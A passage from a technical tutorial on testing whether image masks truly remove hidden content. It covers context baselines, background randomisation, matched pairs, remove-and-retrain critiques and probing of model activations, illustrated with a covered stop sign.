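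| MAE, large | 78.8% | 15.4% | 57.8% |
| DINOv3, large | 85.3% | 33.2% | 79.4% |
| DINOv3, large, with layers added during training | 85.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% |

MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, and DINOv3 learns mainly by matching the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. With the object hidden, the thirteen models in the comparison scored between 11.8% and 37.1%. All of them received the same masked photographs, so the spread reflects differences in the models and their classifiers, and the low scores are a poor measure of how much information remained. The highest score shows that the masked photographs were enough to identify the class at least 37% of the time, and a classifier trained on masked images might have done better.

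The flat fill preserves the object's silhouette, so this baseline doesn't measure context alone. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also left visible a band of pixels along each object's edge that the labels mark as uncertain. A thin red rim around a grey octagon, for example, would be a strong clue that the object is a stop sign. Such remnants, the stronger models or the different photographs may explain the difference between this 33% to 37% and the 13.3% for inpainted backgrounds.

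The researchers ran a similar test on scene labelling, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. Hiding the largest region in each scene lowered DINOv3's score only from 44.7 to 34.4. That score covers the whole image, including the visible parts, so it doesn't separately measure how well the model inferred the hidden region.

*PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) measures more directly what a model infers about a hidden place. Its encoder receives only 49 of an image's 196 patches, and a second network predicts the tokens that the hidden patches would have produced. The researchers trained a linear classifier to label objects using tokens from complete photographs, then applied it unchanged to the predicted tokens. They scored the overlap between the classifier's regions and the true regions for each class, with 100 as a perfect match. The real tokens scored 67.7 and the predicted tokens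 scored 49.1.

Direct leakage cannot explain this result, because the hidden patches never entered the encoder that made the predictions. Extending the content of adjacent visible patches doesn't explain it either, because the score was still 48.4 for hidden patches at least two positions from any visible one. But the visible patches were scattered around a large hidden block, so they probably often included part of the same object. It is easier to infer the rest of a partly visible object, such as a train from its front, than to infer a fully hidden one from its surroundings, such as a sign from a junction.

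The predictions were good enough to use for planning. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, covering the block cut one planner's success rate from 80% to 33%. Filling in the predicted tokens raised it to 59%. But the cover lay on the block, so its position was a clue to where the block was, and some of the improvement may be due to mask leakage.

A model can use the visible surroundings to build a representation of a stop sign at the covered position, in much the same form as if the sign were visible. Some models are trained specifically to do this. Finding such a representation therefore doesn't show that the mask failed to block the hidden pixels.

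### Weakening the clues

If the scene predicts the sign too well, the experimenter can remove the correlation between them or hide more of the scene. Either change makes the photographs or the question less natural.

#### Random backgrounds

To randomise the background, the experimenter cuts each sign out of its photograph, pastes it into a randomly chosen street scene and then masks it. Stop signs and yield signs are now equally likely to appear beside stop lines, so the context baseline falls to 50% if the two signs are equally common. The mask has to extend slightly past the pasted edge, because any of the original background left around the sign would again hint at which sign it was.

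The loss of realism mainly affects the unmasked copies, where the pasted sign is visible. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 86.0% on unmodified photographs but 73.8% when each object was pasted onto a background from another photograph of its own class. Since those backgrounds still suited the objects, much of the 12-point drop probably came from rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting. With backgrounds from random classes, the score fell by another 20 points, to 53.6%. An experimenter who compares masked and unmasked copies should therefore paste the sign in both, rather than use the original photograph as the unmasked case.

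The choice of backgrounds also matters. Across 35 models, Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar backgrounds than on the most similar ones. Accuracy was also 12 to 16 points lower for objects on black, white or noise backgrounds than for the original photographs. A few backgrounds can distort the whole result. In ImageNet-9, one insect background led a network to answer "insect" for up to 52% of the other objects pasted onto it. Using many backgrounds and pairing each one with every type of sign limits this distortion. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) provides a toolkit that places cut-out objects on real scenes, textures and plain fills, along with human ratings of image quality.

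Training on randomised backgrounds is another remedy, but it changes the model instead of the test. In ImageNet-9, it lowered accuracy on backgrounds alone to about 15% and raised accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5%. On unmodified photographs, the same network scored 73.2%, nearly 13 points below the normally trained one, because it no longer used background clues that are usually reliable. Such a network can't stand in for an existing model whose activations someone wants to check.

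#### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, the scene stays the same and only the object changes. The experimenter edits the street photograph so that one copy has a stop sign and the other a yield sign, then covers both with the same mask. Every visible clue now appears once with each answer, so the context baseline is exactly 50%. This extends the swap test to a whole collection. If the masking works, the two masked copies are identical, so no method can tell them apart. If a classifier beats 50% on new pairs, either there is direct leakage or the editing left a trace outside the mask.

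The edit must stay inside the mask. A real sign may cast a shadow on the pavement or be reflected in a shop window, and an octagonal shadow beneath a yield sign reveals that the original was a stop sign. Leaving the stop sign's shadow in both copies keeps the edit inside the mask, but the copy with the yield sign is then physically wrong. That copy also breaks the rules of the road, because it has a yield sign at a stop line. Photographs of the same junction before and after a council replaced the sign would avoid both problems, but they are rare, and the weather, traffic and road markings will usually differ.

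A model can still infer a stop sign from the visible surroundings when the test uses matched pairs or random backgrounds. If a stop line is in view, the model may represent a stop sign in both copies of every pair, although only one copy had a stop sign. Its activations then carry no information about which sign was hidden, even though they represent a stop sign every time. Matched pairs and random backgrounds are good enough for detecting leaks, but a control case that needs activations with no stop sign represented in them requires removing the clues too.

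#### Wider masks

A larger mask can remove the clues by covering the stop line and the junction along with the sign. The remaining pixels still come from a real photograph, but they show less of the street, and a model may respond to the large blank area instead of the missing clues. Zhu and colleagues found that their background network did better when the hidden object took up less of the image, which suggests that hiding more of the surroundings would help. The benefit may grow slowly with mask size, though, since Yamada and Tsai's model worked from a quarter of the patches and still inferred much of the rest.

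Using a separate mask for each clue keeps more of the scene, but it can replace context inference with mask leakage. If the experimenter covers the stop line only in photographs that have one, a grey strip across the lane reveals the line as well as the paint did. The strip has to cover the same part of the road in every photograph, including those without a stop line. Clues that nobody thought to cover, such as brake lights on the car ahead, will still be visible.

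#### Targets unrelated to the scene

The last option is to keep the street scene unchanged and test for a different property. Before photographing and masking each sign, the experimenter flips a coin to decide whether to put a small blue or a small yellow sticker on it, and the target property becomes the sticker's colour. Junctions and stop lines can't predict a coin flip, so the context baseline is 50% by design. The sticker must lie well inside the mask and have the same size and position in both colours.

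Using a sticker on the stop sign as the target keeps the image the most realistic, since real signs do carry stickers, but the result applies to a less interesting property. Chance performance on the sticker would be evidence that the mask blocks small colour differences. It would not show how well a model can infer the stop sign from its surroundings, because the surroundings give no clue to the sticker. The sticker may also be easier to hide than the sign, whose red fills the whole octagon and can survive a blur that erases a small blue dot.

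## Retraining on masked inputs to find what is left

A retraining test estimates how well the mask and the visible junction together predict a covered stop sign. The experimenter masks a collection of photographs, trains a new classifier to name the covered sign from what remains, and measures its accuracy on masked photographs that were not used in training. The classifier can use sign pixels that the mask failed to hide, the mask's outline or the stop line on the road, and the experimenter needs further comparisons to separate their effects.

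### Remove and retrain

The method comes from research on attribution methods. To check whether such a method had found the pixels that matter, researchers used to delete the top-ranked ones and see how far the classifier's accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that the accuracy might fall only because the classifier had never been trained on damaged images. They proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) instead.

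1. Train a classifier, and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour. Do this in the training images and the test images alike.
3. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
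5. Compare this average with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

A good attribution method should make the accuracy fall faster than random removal does.

A ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on clean ImageNet photographs and 0.5% after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new ResNet-50 trained on images masked this way scored 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the input being unfamiliar, and the remaining 10% of the pixels were enough to identify most of the images.

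A small artificial example shows how a model can fail without losing any information about the answer. Each data point has 16 numbers. All of them contain a shared random disturbance, and four also contain a faint signal that determines the label. A linear model can use the twelve signal-free numbers to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. If someone removes those twelve, the model no longer subtracts the disturbance correctly, and its accuracy drops quickly. A retrained model learns to cancel the disturbance using the four remaining numbers, and its accuracy doesn't fall until the signal starts to disappear.

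### Adapting the test to a covered sign

A removal check doesn't require ranking the pixels, because the experimenter has already decided what to hide. The test on the street photographs could run as follows.

1. Apply the same masking procedure and fill to every training and test photograph.
2. Use equal numbers of stop signs and other signs, and keep all photographs of a junction on the same side of the split, as in the mask-only check.
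3. If there are only a few thousand photographs, start from a network that has already learned from other images, since a new one may not learn to recognise a junction. Make sure that its earlier training did not include the same photographs unmasked, because it might remember which sign stood there.
4. Train several times with different random seeds.
5. Train the same kind of network on the comparison inputs in the table below.

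The accuracies are illustrative.

| What the new classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Completely black images | 50% |
| Masks alone | 60% |
| Photographs with the sign painted plain grey | 80% |
| Photographs with the sign blurred | 91% |
| Unmasked photographs | 99% |

The black images check for mistakes in the experiment, such as a file order that reveals the label. The unmasked photographs show that the network can learn the task. If the grey is applied before any step that mixes pixels, the hidden content can't contribute to the 80%, so that figure estimates what the mask and the scene reveal together. The rise from 60% to 80% comes from the scene.

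The further rise to 91% suggests that the blur lets through part of the sign. A generated fill that contains a stop sign could produce a similar rise without direct leakage. A swap test distinguishes these two cases.

Equal scores for the blurred and grey versions would not rule out a leak, because accuracy can miss weak clues. The classifier's average loss is more sensitive, since it also depends on how confident each answer was. Let q be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, and L the average of −log₂ q over the test photographs. With enough test photographs, the information left in the masked images x̃ is at least

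I(x̃; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L.

With equally common answers, a loss of 0.72 bits means that at least 0.28 bits remain.

### What the score means

If accuracy is reliably above chance, the masked photographs still contain usable information about the sign. That information may come from the scene alone, so the score doesn't prove that the masking let hidden pixels through. If the scene does explain the score, the masking has still failed to protect privacy, but it hasn't failed for an experiment on how much a model relies on the sign itself.

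An accuracy at chance shows only that this classifier, with this training, found nothing, and a network can miss information that is present. In *Mask of truth*, for example, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from 1,345 photographs of the retina. Networks trained and tested on full photographs had an AUC of 0.68, while networks that received only the optic disc, the area that doctors examine, reached 0.78. The full photographs contain the disc, so they carry at least as much information, but the networks trained on them used it less well.

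An experimenter can test how informative a chance score is by deliberately leaving some of the hidden content in the input. They could fill the region with 95% grey and 5% of the original sign, retrain the classifier, and repeat with smaller shares of the sign until the classifier scores at chance. If it scores at chance even with 5% of the sign left, then a chance score on the real masking is little evidence that the sign was removed.

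Neither result shows what the original model encodes. The original ResNet-50, for example, used almost none of the information in the damaged ImageNet photographs. Conversely, a large model trained on millions of street scenes may infer a stop sign from clues that a new classifier, trained on 2,000 photographs, never learns to use.

### Skin lesions without the lesion

The best-known retraining test of this kind comes from medicine. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions in close-up photographs, then repeated the training with more and more of each image hidden. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection, and 872 from a teaching atlas, all 299 by 299 pixels. Each network was tested on images with the same kind of mask as its training images.

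They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, which left its shape visible. Next they covered it with a black bounding box, which hid the shape but not the size. Finally, they enlarged every box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, or about 70% of the image, to hide the size.

A follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), repeated all four tests with one change, replacing everything outside the lesion with the same picture, the average of all training images. The AUCs for the ISIC images were as follows.

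| What is hidden | Real skin around the lesion | Average image around the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Lesion, along its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Lesion's bounding box | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Box of at least 250 by 250 pixels | 71.1% | 59.8% |

With the largest boxes and real skin, the networks still scored 71.1%. Networks trained on ISIC and tested on the atlas scored 71.5%, so the clues were not peculiar to one collection. Completely black images gave 50%, as they should. That control rules out some experimental errors, but it can't show whether the boxes leak anything, because an all-black image has no visible box.

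Bissoto and colleagues call the result shocking, partly because it beats the 67% that 157 German dermatologists scored in an earlier study. The dermatologists judged 100 images, 20 of melanomas and 80 of moles, with the lesions in full view. The networks' test sets contained different images and a further type of benign growth, so the comparison doesn't show that a network that can't see the lesion outperforms a doctor who can. The relevant comparison is with 50%, which the networks clearly beat.

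#### Was the clinical information gone?

The researchers state that the largest boxes removed everything that dermatologists' usual checklists rely on. Those checklists include the lesion's diameter, since melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions. But lesions too big for the standard box kept their own, larger boxes, so a network could still recognise the largest lesions by the size of their masks.

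The boxes also revealed the lesion's position. The researchers centred each box on the lesion and cut off any part that ran past the image's edge. When the lesion is in the middle of the image, the box leaves a strip of skin about 24 pixels wide on every side. If the lesion is 40 pixels further left, the strip on the right is about 64 pixels wide and the one on the left disappears. According to *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), lesions in ISIC images tend to be close to the centre, so this clue probably helps with only a minority of images.

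The stated purpose of the 2020 experiment was to measure the influence of the background, but it can also be used to estimate how much the boxes reveal. Once a box covers the lesion and the average image replaces all the skin, the pictures differ only in the box. The last two figures in the right-hand column are therefore mask-only scores. The fitted boxes gave 67.0%, and the enlarged ones gave 59.8%, or 64.1% when the test images came from the atlas. So even the largest boxes left information about size or position, and at least the size is clinically meaningful.

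The visible skin presumably accounts for most of the difference between 59.8% and 71.1%. To find out what in it was informative, Bissoto and colleagues marked seven features by hand in all the images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin. Networks could detect these even when boxes covered 90% of an ISIC image, with AUCs from 71.3% for gel bubbles to 97.9% for patches. But each feature correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. They suggest that networks may combine many weak clues, or pick up differences between cameras and procedures that people can't perceive. They consider the second explanation more likely, but did not test it directly.

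Such clues can be very small. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) cites a model that received only eight background pixels from each photograph in PlantVillage, a collection used for recognising plant diseases. The model reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing. In the street photographs, a similar clue might exist if one camera had photographed most of the stop signs and another most of the yield signs. A model could then predict the covered sign from a few pixels of sky, without using any information about the road.

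#### Later tests on medical images

Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, used masks that follow the lesion's shape. A network given only the masks scored 80.88%, compared with 82.2% for one given the full images. The closeness of these scores is weak evidence that the masks revealed anything, because the masks-only score was exactly the same for all four sets of masks, including one made with far more extreme settings. A network that gave the same answer to every image would produce this pattern, and Trivedi and colleagues don't report how common each answer was.

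Sourget and colleagues ran a more informative test on 93,203 chest X-rays. They hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a bounding box, and trained a separate network on each version. With the box, the AUC was still at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's sex, the patient's birth year and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60. The images without lungs therefore contained more information than those three facts. Some of the extra information may be legitimate medical evidence, since effusion collects around the lungs and may remain visible outside the mask.

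The researchers also tested the networks trained on full X-rays. For every condition, these networks did better on X-rays with the lungs masked than on X-rays showing only the lungs. As the researchers widened the mask step by step, the score for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image. A mask can therefore fail to remove the target property even when it covers nearly everything.

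In the eye photographs, hiding the optic disc lowered the AUC to 0.58, and hiding its bounding box lowered it to 0.44. Both are close to chance, but the networks scored only 0.68 with nothing hidden, so they could easily have failed to detect a weak clue in the surroundings.

### Disputes over retraining scores

ROAR's ranking of attribution methods was controversial from the start. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods did no better than picking pixels at random, and later researchers have attributed this result to various flaws in the test. Most of their objections concern the ranking of attribution methods, so they matter less to someone checking whether covering a sign removes its content.

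#### Two removal orders that disagree

If an attribution method is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the pixels it rates most important are removed first, and slowly when the pixels it rates least important are removed first. The two removal orders should therefore rank methods similarly. Rong and colleagues tested this with eight methods on CIFAR-10, retraining the classifier each time. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With noisy linear imputation, it rose to 0.61.

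Mask leakage explains why filling with a fixed colour could make the ranking of methods depend on the order in which pixels are removed. If a method's masks trace the object's outline, a new classifier can recognise the outline whether the object or its surroundings are hidden, so its accuracy is high in both cases. High accuracy counts against the method when the important pixels are removed first, and in its favour when the unimportant ones are. With the fixed colour, a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last among four variants in one order and first in the other. With the better fill, the four variants had the same ranking in both orders.

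In a removal check, accuracy gained from the mask's outline is a real finding, as long as the mask-only score is available to show where that accuracy comes from.

Rong and colleagues also propose a procedure without retraining, remove-and-debias (ROAD), which fills the masked pixels by noisy linear imputation and tests the original classifier. Its rankings correlated with those from retraining at 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the removal order, and it took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. These results support skipping retraining when ranking methods, but not when checking removal. A removal check depends on how far the accuracy is above chance, and two sets of accuracies can have the same order even when one is much lower.

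#### Blurry masks

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring an attribution method's output can improve its score. The blur uses neither the image nor the model, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about how the model works. But a Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy, which means a better score under ROAR, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections. Another filter, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby, did so in 74. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so ROAD's better fill did not solve the problem.

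They prove with a small example that a score can improve even as the attribution loses all information about the model. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the left one. An attribution method marks the pixel that a model relies on, which is the left one for half of the models and the right one for the rest. The marked pixel is then removed by setting it to 0. Removing the right pixel leaves the label visible, so a retrained classifier can be right 75% of the time overall. If a processing step ignores the method and always marks the left pixel, the classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, a perfect ROAR score, although the marks no longer depend on the model.

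Song and colleagues attribute the effect in real images to the shape of the removed area. A blurred ranking removes pixels in solid patches, while a noisy one removes scattered pixels whose neighbours still show roughly what was there. They compared the two extremes on photographs of 200 bird species, choosing the pixels at random in both cases.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
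|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Among the attribution methods tested without added blur, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported an earlier hint of this. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, its ROAR performance rose to match that of two methods with smoother maps.

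This is a serious problem for ranking attribution methods, but it doesn't make a removal check misleading. A solid rectangle scores lower because it removes more information, which is what the check should measure. The table also limits what we can conclude from the 63.53% in the ImageNet experiment, because that figure came from scattered pixels. A covered sign is a solid block, which is much harder to recover from its neighbours.

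#### Pixels that count against the answer

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point to a different flaw in ROAR. Many attribution methods give a pixel a negative score if it makes the model's answer less likely. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels remain, even though they may be very informative.

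Suppose a classifier distinguishes many types of road sign, and a patch of red appears in 40 photographs of stop signs and 60 of "do not enter" signs. Red is more common in the "do not enter" photographs, so it gets a positive score there and a negative one in the stop sign photographs. ROAR then removes the red from the 60 photographs and leaves it in the 40. The share of red patches that belong to stop signs rises from 40% to 100%, and a retrained classifier can learn this. Cai and colleagues prove that the information in such shared features increases in this way.

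A pixel can get a negative score while supporting the right answer. If the scores for "stop sign" and "yield sign" both start at 0, and the pixel adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second, the probability of a stop sign falls from 50% to 27%.

This matters when an attribution map decides what to mask. Hiding only the pixels that most favour "stop sign" may leave parts of the sign visible, and a retraining test would correctly show that the sign can still be identified. The simplest remedy is to rank the pixels by the absolute value of their scores. A rectangle drawn by hand around the sign is unaffected, because it hides every pixel inside it regardless of score.

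#### Clues that duplicate each other

Retrained accuracy may also stay high until the last of several equivalent clues is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this for redundant features, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric version. If two images differ clearly in two pixels, a classifier can tell them apart until both pixels are removed. ROAR therefore gives the same result for a method that ranks the two pixels correctly and one that reverses them.

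If the sign and the stop line both identify the junction, accuracy in a removal check should stay high when only the sign is covered. Park and colleagues instead shift the whole image in the direction that the attribution method marks, then use a diffusion model to make the result look natural again. That may compare attribution methods more fairly, but it can't test a fixed mask because it changes pixels throughout the photograph.

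### Keeping pixels and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues mainly propose reversing the test. Keep-and-retrain keeps the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important and hides the rest, so a good method should give high accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues found that it ranked integrated gradients first in all three of their small-scale tests, whereas under ROAR its rank ranged from best to worst. They take this as evidence that the reversed test works, because they expected integrated gradients to rank first on theoretical grounds. But that expectation is not an independent measure of quality, and in a later test on a transformer, integrated gradients did hardly better than random.

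Keep-and-retrain can't replace a removal check, which tests whether the rest of the photograph is sufficient to answer the question. High accuracy from the sign alone shows that the sign is sufficient, but the rest of the photograph can be sufficient too.

Their other change, which is more useful here, is to fine-tune the original network on a fraction of the masked images instead of training a new one. In the version that needs the least compute, they freeze every layer except the last, which turns the final activations into an answer. With 10% of the images and 10% of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

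Freezing the layers also changes what the test measures. A new network trained on the masked street photographs may learn to use a stop line that the original model ignores. The original model may learn to do the same if all its layers can change during fine-tuning. A high score then no longer describes the model the experimenter started with. If only the last layer can change, it has to work with the activations the original model already produces. A score above the mask-only and chance levels would then show that those activations contain information about the covered sign. A score at chance wouldn't rule out that the information is in an earlier layer, or in a form that a single layer can't extract.

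## Decoding the hidden content from the activations

A probe can test the activations at any layer and position, while fine-tuning only the last layer tests them at a single point in the model. For the street photograph, the probe is a small classifier that takes activations from the masked image and predicts whether the covered sign was a stop sign. Training the probe doesn't change the model, so any information the probe decodes was already in the activations.

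A linear probe computes

P(stop sign) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is a list of activations, such as the 768 numbers at one position. The probe learns a weight for each number (w) and a constant (b), and σ turns the total into a probability. A nonlinear probe adds a layer or two of simple units, which lets it use combinations of activations. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the sign was a stop sign whenever they match. The linear probe with the lowest loss then gives every photograph a probability of 50%, while a small nonlinear probe can be right every time.

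### Running the probes

1. Define the target property so that every photograph has a clear answer, such as "stop sign or yield sign", and take the labels from the unmasked originals. Use equal numbers of both.
2. Divide the photographs into training, validation and test sets, keeping all photographs of a junction in the same set.
3. Mask every photograph, run the model, and record the activations at every layer. Record them at the covered positions, at the positions bordering the mask and at the summary token. If the model drops the covered tokens, only the last two exist.
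4. Train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the masked photographs for each layer and kind of position.
5. On the same split, train a predictor that receives only the visible content, another that receives only the mask, and a set of probes with shuffled labels.
6. Pick the best probe on the validation set and run it once on the test set.

The last step matters because the procedure produces 72 probes, one for each combination of twelve layers, three kinds of position and two kinds of probe. If the activations contained nothing about the sign and each probe had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would still be three or four false alarms on average.

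Training probes on shuffled labels mainly helps find errors in the split between training and test photographs. A linear probe with 768 activations and a constant can usually fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 769 training photographs, so its training accuracy doesn't show that the activations contain the hidden content. If probes trained on shuffled labels score above 50% on the test set, the same scenes are probably in both sets.

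The network from the retraining test can serve as the predictor for visible content, but it may have learned less about streets than the model under study. A fairer comparison runs the same model on two masked versions of the images. To check a blur, for example, the experimenter also covers the signs in solid grey, confirms with a swap test that the grey blocks the hidden pixels, and trains identical probes on both versions. Both sets of probes then benefit equally from what the model has learned about junctions.

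### Where to look

The covered positions are the natural place to start decoding. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced the tokens on an object with an average token, which greatly reduced the models' ability to identify the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found in three models that removing an object's tokens did more damage than removing the same number of random tokens or the same number of tokens ranked highest by an attribution method. These experiments measure which tokens the models need, but other tokens may hold traces of the object that the models don't need.

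Such traces can spread as the model processes an image. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) compared classifiers' activations on images with and without a visual cue, such as a water background behind a bird. In early layers, replacing the activations at the cue's position undid most of its effect on the answer. In a typical image, this stopped working 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the difference between the two sets of activations had usually begun to spread to other positions. A background covers much of the picture, so the trace of a small sign may spread less, but a probe limited to the masked positions could still miss it.

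Probing the summary token alone isn't enough either. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained linear probes to classify ImageNet photographs from the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the middle layers, probes on the summary token were less accurate than probes on ordinary image tokens, and they became more accurate only in the final layers.

### Why the probe needs masked training photographs

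Training the probe on ordinary photographs, where the sign is visible, would be easier, but the probe would then work on masked photographs only if the model encodes a covered sign in the same place and form as a visible one. For example, the probe may learn to detect red at the sign's position and fail on masked photographs in which the only trace of the sign is in the wall tokens.

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, studied masking in a small transformer. Their images are boards of coloured tiles, with objects made of tiles in fixed arrangements, much as eyes and a mouth make a face. They replaced some tiles with an "unknown" marker and trained the network to predict the missing ones. They then trained linear probes on the visible tiles to identify which object a tile belonged to, and applied the probes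 to the masked tiles. The probes transferred better in later layers, and perfectly at some attention steps.

Some boards contained larger objects made of several smaller ones, and the researchers hid one of the smaller objects completely. From the second attention layer onwards, probes could identify the larger object from the masked tiles, but they did poorly on the visible tiles at every stage. A probe trained only on visible tiles would have missed this information.

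A probe trained on unmasked photographs is still useful as an extra test. If it detects a stop sign in the activations from a masked photograph, the model is representing the covered sign much as it represents a visible one, and the masked photograph can't be used as a control.

### Positive controls

A probe that scores at chance is informative only if the same setup can find the target property when it is present. This can be checked by running the probes on unmasked photographs, where they should identify nearly every sign. If they don't, the labels, the recordings or the training are faulty. This is an easy test, though, because the sign is in full view.

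In the harder test, the experimenter plants a weak leak by mixing a small share of the original sign into the grey fill, as in the retraining test. The check's sensitivity is the smallest share that newly trained probes can detect.

If the probes miss the planted leak, the model may have discarded the faint trace before the recorded layer, or the probes may be too weak to find it. The experimenter can tell which by planting the leak directly in the activations instead, shifting every stop sign's activations slightly along a fixed direction and every yield sign's slightly the opposite way.

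The result can depend on how much training data the probe has. Suppose the 768 activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the planted shift is 0.33. Someone who knew the direction of the shift could identify its sign 63% of the time. A simple linear probe, which compares the average activations of the two groups, has to estimate the direction from examples. It would be right about 55% of the time with 1,000 training photographs and about 61% with 20,000.

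### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many adjustable weights may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this in language models. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

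selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain on the real task may come from its greater capacity. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the usual way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

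A control task for photographs needs a feature that recurs in both the training and test sets. Mask positions do, but junctions don't, because the split puts each junction in only one set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two position-based controls for probes that predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves only the link between position and label.

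The second control suits the street photographs. Overhead signs are rarely stop signs, so a probe could score well by using the mask's height. Shuffling the labels among photographs with the mask in the same place preserves the relationship between position and label. If the probe does better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it is using something besides position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind control tasks. Its probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. The reasoning assumes that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. However, the activations may encode each word's identity so clearly that any labelling of words is easy to learn.

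Low selectivity is also less of a problem in a removal check than in research on how a model encodes grammar. If a large nonlinear probe identifies covered signs at new junctions, and the visible scene and the mask can't explain its score, then information about the signs has reached the activations, however complicated the probe is. A removal check should therefore include the strongest probe that the training data can support, and use selectivity to help judge what information the probe is using.

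### Measuring what the activations add

Subtracting the context predictor's score from the probe's can hide a leak, because the two may rely on different clues. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline information to both probes instead. If B is the baseline and φ(X) the activations, the result is

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The square brackets mean that the probe receives both lists joined into one. The first probe receives the baseline and the activations, and the second receives the baseline and a row of zeros. Because both probes receive the baseline, the activations no longer score lower for lacking information that the baseline contains.

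In the earlier example of a faulty blur, the stop line provides 0.28 bits of information and the trace of the sign's colour provides 0.12 bits. If the activations contained only the colour trace, subtracting the scores would give −0.16 bits, which would look like no leak. Conditional probing would give the correct gain of 0.08 bits. Performance has to be measured by average loss, because accuracy would not show this gain.

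The difference can change conclusions about real models. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted a baseline score, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model. Using conditional probing, they found that only the information already available from the word itself was fading.

For the street photographs, B should contain the context predictor's output and a description of the mask. Even then, a positive result may come from a clue in the scene that the predictor missed, rather than from a leak. Adding the activations from the verified grey version to B largely removes this problem.

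#### Usable information

These differences measure usable information, which Xu and colleagues define for a chosen family of predictors, V. The uncertainty left after someone sees X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct answer y. Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty compared with predictors that receive nothing:

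I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures the information that linear probes can extract, which is zero in the example with two matching activations, even though the activations hold a full bit about the sign. A failed probe at layer 3 doesn't show that a probe at layer 10 will fail, because later layers can make the same information easier to extract.

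### Reconstructing the picture

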